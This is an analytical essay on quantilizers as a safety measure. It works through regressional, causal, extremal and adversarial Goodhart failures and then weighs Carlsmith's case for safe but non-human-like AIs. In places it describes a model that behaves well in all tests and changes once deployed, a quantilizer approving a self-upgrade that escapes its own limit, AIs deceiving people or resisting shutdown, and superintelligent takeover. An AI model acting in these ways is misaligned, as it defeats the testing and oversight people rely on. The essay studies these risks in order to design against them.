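*Embedded Agency* warns that selecting harder will seem to improve performance, while raising the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". This is part of its discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. It describes four ways this can happen, which tend to appear, roughly, at successively higher levels of optimisation. They have quite different effects on a quantilizer.

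**Regressional** failure is gradual. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get good players on average, but not as good as their height suggests, because height is an imperfect guide to ability. If true values and errors in the score follow bell curves with the same spread, half of the apparent gain is real at every q, so a smaller q still improves the outcome even as the shortfall grows. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the apparent gain rises from 2.5 to 4.8 standard deviations of the true value, and the real gain rises from 1.2 to 2.4.

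A designer who knows how the score's errors are distributed can recover much of the loss. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. A naive quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the overrated half and gains nothing. But a score near 10 almost certainly has an error of +10, so the designer can subtract it. After this correction, the same q gains 0.8 standard deviations.

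In the **causal** case, the measure goes with good work but doesn't cause it. Suppose the nurse writes longer notes and makes fewer errors when she is well rested. Selecting for long notes makes the system write long notes, but it doesn't reduce errors, because the nurse's accuracy came from rest. If 10% of her notes are long, all the system's notes are already long at q = 0.1, so lowering q further does little more damage of this kind.

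**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when strong selection pushes the system into a range where the score no longer tracks what people want. *Embedded Agency* describes this as especially worrying because weak optimisation may not reveal the problem. A human base distribution narrows the range but doesn't eliminate the danger. Suppose one human action in 10,000 is strange and harmful but outscores all the others. Such actions make up 0.1% of the system's choices at q = 0.1, 1% at q = 0.01, 10% at q = 0.001 and all of them at q = 0.0001.

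A quantilizer can't fail without some transition, because halving q keeps the better half of the same slice and so can at most double the expected hidden cost. The last step would still feel sudden to a designer who lowers q tenfold at a time. A designer who lowers q slowly and watches 1,000 supervised choices at q = 0.01 should see about ten strange actions, which is a useful warning if people can recognise and survive them. There is no comparable guarantee for an ordinary maximiser, since a small change in its options can change its behaviour completely.

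In the **adversarial** case, some agent deliberately manipulates the score. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and that one arising from the system's own optimisation may not appear until the optimisation is strong enough. Lowering q slowly therefore provides little protection, because a learned model of the human could behave well in every test at every q, then change suddenly when put to use.

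The order of the four is approximate, because the teachers who drill their pupils after learning how a school hires cause an adversarial failure even at q = 1.

A quantilizer could also undo its own restraint. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilization procedure when it improves itself or builds another agent. Suppose that one time in a hundred, the clerk would approve new software that selects much harder, because it looks like a routine upgrade. If the upgrade scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer approves it every time, and its original q then doesn't affect how the new software behaves.

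### Safe without being human-like

The analysis so far measures risk by how far a system moves from human behaviour. Carlsmith challenges the idea behind that measure in an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless.

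Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. But he thinks they need to be exactly right only in an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. An AI can reject an option because of what the action is, much as an honest person doesn't calculate the consequences before refusing to lie. He thinks this reluctance doesn't have to rest on human concepts, as long as it leads to safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make.

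A strange but safe habit can have the same probability ratio as a dangerous one. Suppose that one time in fifty the clerk asks her manager before spending the shop's money, and one time in fifty she takes something from the till. A system that always asks and a system that always steals both have a ratio of 50. The ratio is a sensible measure for someone who can't tell which departures from the clerk's usual behavior are good, but someone who can has no reason to treat the two systems alike.

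A designer could combine the two approaches by removing forbidden actions from the human policy before quantilizing. If the clerk does something forbidden 10% of the time, removing those actions makes each of the others 1/0.9 times as likely, an increase of about 11%. The system can then take any remaining action at most 1/(0.9q) times as often as the clerk does, up from 1/q, and it never takes a forbidden action that the filter detects.

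Carlsmith acknowledges the standard worry that an AI with long-term goals may find the nearest harmful option that nobody has prohibited. The quantilizer offers some protection. If the clerk would use a loophole once in a million times, the system uses it at most once in 90,000 at q = 0.1.

His account also suggests that the time span covered by the score matters. Power is mainly useful to an AI whose goals run long enough for it to gain power and then use it. Extra money or computer access is of little use to a quantilizer that scores each reply by whether the customer leaves satisfied, but very useful to one that scores replies by profits over ten years. The first might reasonably use a smaller quantile than the second, even if both start from the same clerk's policy.

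However, two of Carlsmith's concessions favour staying close to people. He accepts that stranger motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down chances to seize control. A small q makes prediction harder too, because the system then depends on behaviour that people have rarely seen. In a record of 100,000 of the clerk's actions, only about 100 are the kind that a 0.001-quantilizer would take.
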